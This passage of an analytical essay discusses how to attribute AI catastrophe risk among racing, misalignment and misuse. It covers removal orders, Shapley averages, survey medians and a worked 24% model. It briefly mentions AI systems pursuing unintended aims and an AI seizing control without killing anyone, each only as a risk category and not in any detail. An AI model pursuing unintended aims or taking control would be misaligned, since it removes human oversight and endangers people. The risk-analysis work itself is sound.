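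Part of this dispute may be about how to count events that involve both AI and another cause. Suppose two experts agree that, of the 15 percentage points of risk, 6 come from AI alone, 5 from causes unrelated to AI, and 4 from events that need both, such as a war between hostile states that starts only because an AI system raises a false alarm. One expert counts these wars as AI-related and gives AI 10 of the 15 points, or 67%, while the other counts them as wars and gives AI 6, or 40%. The first figure is AI's share if we remove it first and the second is its share if we remove it last, so the experts disagree only about the order.

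The survey's wording allows both answers. The report describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and as AI-related in others. A false alarm that starts a war might fit the second description better.

AI might play some part in all 15 points of risk even though 5 of those points would remain without it. An expert who counts every catastrophe involving AI would then attribute 100% of the risk to AI, although removing AI would prevent only 67% of it. The rest of the dispute is about facts. Asking each expert how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had no part in the world's weapons, laboratories and infrastructure could show which of them disagree about the facts. The two experts in the example would both say 5%.

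The published medians are not a reliable basis for calculating further shares, because the medians of two questions may not match any one forecaster's answers. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 10% and 12%, and the risk from any cause at 15%, 11% and 30%. The medians are 10% and 15%, which gives a share of 67%. The forecasters' own shares are 7%, 91% and 40%, so the median share is 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this error by calculating the ratio for each respondent before taking the median.

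Even every respondent's answers would not be enough to calculate the shares of risk due to misalignment, misuse and racing. The survey compares two speeds of progress, which is enough to estimate the effect of removing one cause. It contains no forecast for a world where AI is aligned but developers still race, or for one where the race is over but AI is still misaligned.

### Adding up 24 risks

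MIT's survey covers many more causes. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments take no further measures against them.

Adding these up gives at least 180%, which could be an average number of catastrophes but not a probability. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of turning out catastrophically, we should expect 1.8 catastrophes on average. The chance of at least one would depend on how much the risks overlap. It would be 10% if all 18 always occurred together, 85% if they were independent, and up to 100% if they tended to exclude one another. The experts rated each risk separately, so we can't tell from their answers which of these is closest to the truth.

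Considerable overlap seems likely, because the list includes competitive dynamics alongside some of the hazards they amplify. Suppose a developer rushes out a model without proper testing, and criminals use it to shut down a country's hospitals. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and perhaps governance failure. Each rating would be reasonable by itself, because each of the four may have been necessary.

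Dividing each rating by the total would make the ratings add up to 100% but would not turn them into sequential fractions. In the illustrative three-cause model, the separate fractions for racing, misalignment and misuse add up to 147.2%. Dividing by that total gives racing 34.9%, but its sequential fraction is at least 50% in some of the six orders and less than 5% in the rest. The survey's ratings are even less suitable, because they estimate how likely each risk is to end in catastrophe, whereas a fraction requires an estimate of how much less likely a catastrophe would be without that risk.

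The 24 ratings also concern different harms, so they cannot be treated as shares of a single outcome. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or caused an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

The experts gave a second set of ratings, assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics was not among them. The ratings don't show how much easing competition alone would help, because the scenario reduces all 24 risks at once. Compulsory safety tests, for example, would make competition less harmful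 and weapons harder to obtain. The two sets of ratings are like the first and last rows of a removal table, without the rows that would show the effect of reducing each risk in turn.

### The forecasts still missing

For misalignment, misuse and racing, a full set would have eight forecasts of the same outcome over the same period, one for each combination of causes removed, from none to all three. The least familiar questions would be those that remove two causes, such as "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050 if developers never cut back on safety to compete and no AI system pursues unintended aims, but people can still misuse AI?"

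The forecast risk may be above zero even with all three causes absent. For smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, one of the causes the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected most often was an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If the AI was pursuing its intended task, such an error may be neither misalignment nor misuse, and it could happen without a race.

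In the illustrative model, the order of removal matters most between racing and misalignment, and four of the eight forecasts would be enough to measure that effect. These are the present risk (24% in the model), the risk without racing (11.68%), the risk without misalignment (5%) and the risk without either (4%). Racing's share is 51.3% if we remove it first and 4.2% if we remove it second, after misalignment.

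Even without the last of the four forecasts, we could limit racing's share. Removing misalignment leaves a risk of 5%, so removing racing next can't lower the risk by more than 5 percentage points. Racing's share immediately after misalignment is therefore at most 5/24, or 20.8%. Forecasts that remove one cause at a time can sometimes prove that the order matters a great deal, but they can't give the exact shares.

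Multiplying the fractions of risk left after removing each cause alone does not reliably fill the gap. In the model, removing racing alone leaves 48.7% of the risk, and removing misalignment alone leaves 20.8%. Multiplying these gives 10.1% of the original 24%, or 2.4%, but the correct figure for removing both is 4%. Using 2.4% would raise racing's share after misalignment is removed from 4.2% to 10.7%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that the probabilities of different endpoints of an AI catastrophe cannot generally be multiplied, because one may depend on another.

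They distinguish three endpoints: biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency. This distinction also shows why we can't assemble the eight forecasts from different publications. If AI took control without killing anyone, that would be a takeover in Greenblatt's sense and perhaps an existential catastrophe in Ord's, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would exclude it.

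The questions should also describe interventions, like Ord's button, instead of asking forecasters to imagine learning that there was no race. They could specify a treaty that begins now and that every developer obeys, as long as every question about racing uses the same treaty.

An advantage of asking people directly is that they don't have to decide which cause is upstream. A forecaster who imagines a whole period without misuse can allow for a slower race without describing each step of the feedback between misuse and the race.

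Each forecaster would have to answer all eight questions so that the shares could be calculated separately for each person. The panel's average shares would then add up to its average joint fraction, but its median shares would not necessarily add up to the average or median joint fraction.

Small errors would still matter, because the effect of order depends on several forecasts at once. If someone whose real opinions matched the model gave four answers that were each off by one percentage point (23%, 12.68%, 6% and 3%), the difference between racing's two shares would fall from 47 points to 32. With risks as low as the 0.08% in the slow scenario, errors of a tenth of a point would make the shares meaningless.

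The number of forecasts needed doubles with each added cause, so separating all 24 risks in MIT's survey would require 16,777,216 forecasts. Separating only the seven domains into which the survey groups those risks would still require 128.

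## Reporting shares when no order is agreed

Someone with all eight forecasts would still have six answers to how much of the risk comes from racing, one for each removal order, and would have to decide what to publish. The table applies four reporting methods to the illustrative model, which has a total risk of 24%.

| What to report | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
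| Range over all six orders | 0–51.3% | 32.0–83.3% | 15.3–20.8% | 100% in each order |
| Average over all six orders | 26.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 100% |
| Average over the two orders that remove racing first | 51.3% | 32.7% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Single-cause fractions, with no split | 51.3% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 147.2% (joint fraction 100%) |

### The range over all orders

A range doesn't commit anyone to an order, and it can settle some comparisons. Here, for example, misalignment's lowest share is above misuse's highest.

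Neither the lowest shares nor the highest can all occur in the same order, though. The three lowest add up to 47.3% and the three highest to 155.5%, so a reader who combined the highest figures for racing and misalignment would count much of the same harm twice. The range for racing also includes 25%, but no order gives it a share between 4.2% and 50%. It is more informative to write that racing accounts for less than 5% of the risk if we remove it after misalignment and at least 50% if we remove it before.

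Economists have the same problem when they divide a country's growth among its determinants. In *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, Dietzenbacher and Los (1998) calculated 24 equivalent divisions for the Netherlands between 1986 and 1992 and found that the results varied a great deal. The average of two "polar" divisions, which change the determinants in opposite orders, was remarkably close to the average of all 24. In the AI model, averaging any order with its reverse also gives shares within one percentage point of the full average. Another shortcut, using mid-point weights, gave Dietzenbacher and Los an almost exact division, but they warned that it "only conceals the problem" of how much the results vary. Publishing a full average without a range also conceals this variation.

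### What averaging does

The average attributable fraction is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over all removal orders. It is also called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. The average gives every order equal weight, and the averaged shares still add up to the joint fraction because the shares in each order do. Ferguson and O'Connell call it the most convincing way to divide a joint fraction.

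We can see what the average does by breaking the 24 points of risk into parts:

| Part of the risk | Percentage points | How the average divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment without racing | 8 | All to misalignment |
| Misuse without racing | 4 | All to misuse |
| Racing's effect on misalignment | 12 | Half to each |
| Racing's effect on misuse | 1 | Half to each |
| Overlap between the hazards without racing | −0.32 | Half each to misalignment and misuse |
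| Extra overlap with racing | −0.68 | A third to each cause |

The overlaps are negative because misalignment and misuse might both cause a catastrophe in the same period, and we count that only once in the total. Racing's share is 6 + 0.5 − 0.23 = 6.27 points, or 26.1% of the risk. The 6 is half of the 12 points that need both racing and misalignment. No forecast could show that half is the right amount, because all 12 points disappear if we remove either one.

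Data can't show that averaging is correct, because average and sequential fractions both follow exactly from the same set of risks. Columbia Public Health notes that Rückinger and colleagues thought the average gave the most plausible results in their comparison, but that no statistical test can choose between the two.

Equal division has to be justified on principle. *Asymmetric Shapley values* sets out four properties that only the Shapley value has together. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, a cause that never changes the risk gets no share. Third, if we add two risks together, each cause's share of the sum, in percentage points, is the sum of its shares of the two. Fourth, two causes that always have the same effect get equal shares. Any fixed weighting of the orders has the first three properties, so the case for equal weights depends on the fourth.

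The gas leak and the spark get 50% each, which seems fair. In the pure chain, A and B also get 50% each, which is more doubtful because A produced B. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". With AI we are not wholly ignorant, since we have some idea of how racing affects the other two causes.

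The average also depends on how finely we list the causes. Suppose the race needs both rivalry between companies and the absence of any rule restraining it, and we list these as two causes. Three causes now share the 12 points equally, and two of them are parts of racing. Racing's combined average rises from 26.1% to 34.7%, and misalignment's falls from 56.7% to 48.6%, although only the list has changed. If we remove both parts of racing together before anything else, their share is still 51.3%.

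An average share also doesn't predict what removing a cause would achieve. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models eleven barriers that can stop people from challenging or correcting an algorithm's decision. Removing one barrier achieves almost nothing while the other ten remain, yet people's lack of legal knowledge has the largest average share, at 11.0%. The paper sensibly presents these shares as an allocation within a model, not a causal claim. In the AI model, removing racing would not lower the risk by 26.1% of its original level at any stage in any order.

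### Giving some orders more weight

Averaging over all orders gives implausible orders the same weight as plausible ones. Three of the six orders remove misalignment while developers are still racing. Someone who doubts that anyone could solve alignment during a race might exclude those three orders, which would raise racing's average share from 26.1% to 50.9%.

Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, suggest the less drastic change of giving plausible orders a higher probability when sampling them. They add that if only one order were possible and we knew which, its sequential fractions would be the correct division. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats a family of methods as averages over the orders, where the methods differ only in the probability they give each order.

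In the AI model, let p be the total weight on the three orders that remove racing before misalignment, and 1 − p the total weight on the other three. If the weight is split equally within each group, racing's average share is about 1.4% + 49.5% × p, which exceeds misalignment's only if p is above 81%. Someone who thinks it twice as likely that the race will end first as that alignment will be solved first (p of about 67%) should still give misalignment the larger average share.

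This calculation makes sense if each order's weight is the probability that people will tackle the causes in that order. It makes less sense if the weights reflect how natural each order seems, because there may be no correct order to be uncertain about.

The third row of the opening table averages shares over only the two orders that start with racing, on the grounds that racing is upstream. Averaging these two is uncontroversial, because no share in either order is more than 0.7 percentage points from the average. Excluding the other four orders matters more, because it almost doubles racing's share.

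In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige developed the general method for restricting orders, but it is easy to apply to risks in the wrong direction. Their "distal" version *adds* inputs to a prediction, starting with known causal ancestors. For risks, adding racing first gives the same shares as removing it last, which average 0% for racing, 81.25% for misalignment and 18.75% for misuse over the two possible orders. To remove racing first, we have to use their "proximate" version, which puts descendants first, or define the quantity being divided as the risk prevented by a set of removals. Programs such as *shapr* rely on the user to specify the causal order, so they won't necessarily catch the mistake.

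The three researchers use opposite directions for different questions. To explain a model that predicts people's incomes, they put age, sex, race and native country before education, marital status and other characteristics that these can affect. Sex has a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but in this order it has the largest share of any input. To look for discrimination in invented university admissions data, they put the applicant's choice of department before gender. Gender's share is then zero in the data where men do better only because of the departments they apply to, and above zero in the data where men also benefit from unrecorded referrals. Gender influences department in the causal graph for both datasets, but the order depends on whether the researchers want to count that influence.

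### Choosing a rule for the joint cases

Luo and colleagues reach the average without using removal orders. They group the lung cancers of workers with both exposures by which exposures were necessary for each cancer. They then divide responsibility within each group according to a rule, and each exposure's share is its average responsibility over all the cancers.

Their simplest rule gives all the responsibility to one exposure if the cancer needed only that one, and divides it equally if the cancer needed both or if either was enough. This gives smoking 51.77% and asbestos 45.57%, exactly the averages of their shares under the two removal orders. The results match because, when both exposures were needed or either was enough, one order gives all the responsibility to smoking and the other gives it all to asbestos, so averaging the orders also divides it equally.

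They also try three other rules on the same four risks:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Larger background share | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |

The workplace-oriented rule is for cases where a negligent employer seems more to blame than a smoker. It assigns asbestos 60% of the responsibility for cancers that needed both exposures, and 20% for those that needed only smoking, because the employer created a hazardous environment. Giving a weight of two thirds to the order that removes asbestos first would produce about the same share for asbestos. The figures are ranges because the four risks don't determine how many cancers there are of each kind. Under equal division, the unknown number cancels out.

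From the same risks, one rule therefore assigns more than half of the responsibility to smoking and another assigns more than half to asbestos. Every removal order leaves 2.66% as background, whereas the last rule assigns 37.38% to background factors, on the view that a worker's own vulnerability contributed to cancers that the exposures caused.

A court may not want to divide responsibility. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), in which exposure to asbestos at work had raised a claimant's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, to only about 1.18 times the risk from background exposure. Removing the workplace exposure would have lowered the risk by about 15%, but the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to that exposure because it had materially increased the risk.

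Some conclusions hold whichever rule is used. When Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone from 0.67% to 4.00% and leave the other risks unchanged, asbestos has a larger share than smoking in both removal orders and under all four rules, including the one designed to count against smokers.

### Reporting fractions without a split

The last row of the opening table avoids these choices by not dividing the risk. Each fraction measures a definite quantity, such as how far the risk would fall if developers stopped racing and nobody intervened on anything else. This is enough for someone choosing a first target. Mason and Tu recommend reporting single-cause fractions and the joint fraction even when a report also includes a sequential division.

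Readers may still try to add the fractions up, so the joint fraction should appear beside them with an explanation of why the sum is larger. Calculating how much a second removal would achieve also requires the joint fractions for pairs. In the AI model, these are 83.3% for racing and misalignment, 66.7% for racing and misuse, and 100% for misalignment and misuse. Racing's share after misalignment is removed is therefore 83.3% minus misalignment's single-cause fraction of 79.2%, or about 4%.

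Three causes have only seven single and joint fractions, and publishing all of them lets readers who disagree about the order calculate the shares themselves. Ten causes have 1,023, which are too many for a table but can be published in a data file.

Statistical uncertainty needs to be treated separately from the effect of order. In a Norwegian survey of chronic cough, Ferguson and colleagues estimated average fractions of 35.0% for smoking, 12.7% for living in a town or the country, and 12.5% for gas or dust at work. The 95% confidence interval for smoking was 25.3% to 44.6%. That interval describes how much the average might differ in another sample of people. It doesn't include the effect of choosing another order. A larger survey would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce that effect.

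A report that divides a risk should therefore state five things, which for the AI model would be:

- The causes are racing, misalignment and misuse, with racing listed as one cause. The outcome is an AI catastrophe within a fixed period, and its present risk is 24%.
- At the reference levels, developers don't cut back on safety to compete, no AI system pursues unintended aims, and nobody deliberately uses AI to cause harm.
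- The main figures are averages over all six removal orders with equal weights: 26.1% for racing, 56.7% for misalignment and 17.1% for misuse.
- Over those orders, racing's share ranges from 0 to 51.3%, misalignment's from 32.0% to 83.3% and misuse's from 15.3% to 20.8%. Racing's share depends almost entirely on whether its removal comes before or after that of misalignment.
- The purpose is to divide a fixed research budget among three teams that have agreed to split the credit for joint effects equally. A government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty against racing should use 51.3% if misalignment will remain and 4.2% if it expects only misalignment to have gone.
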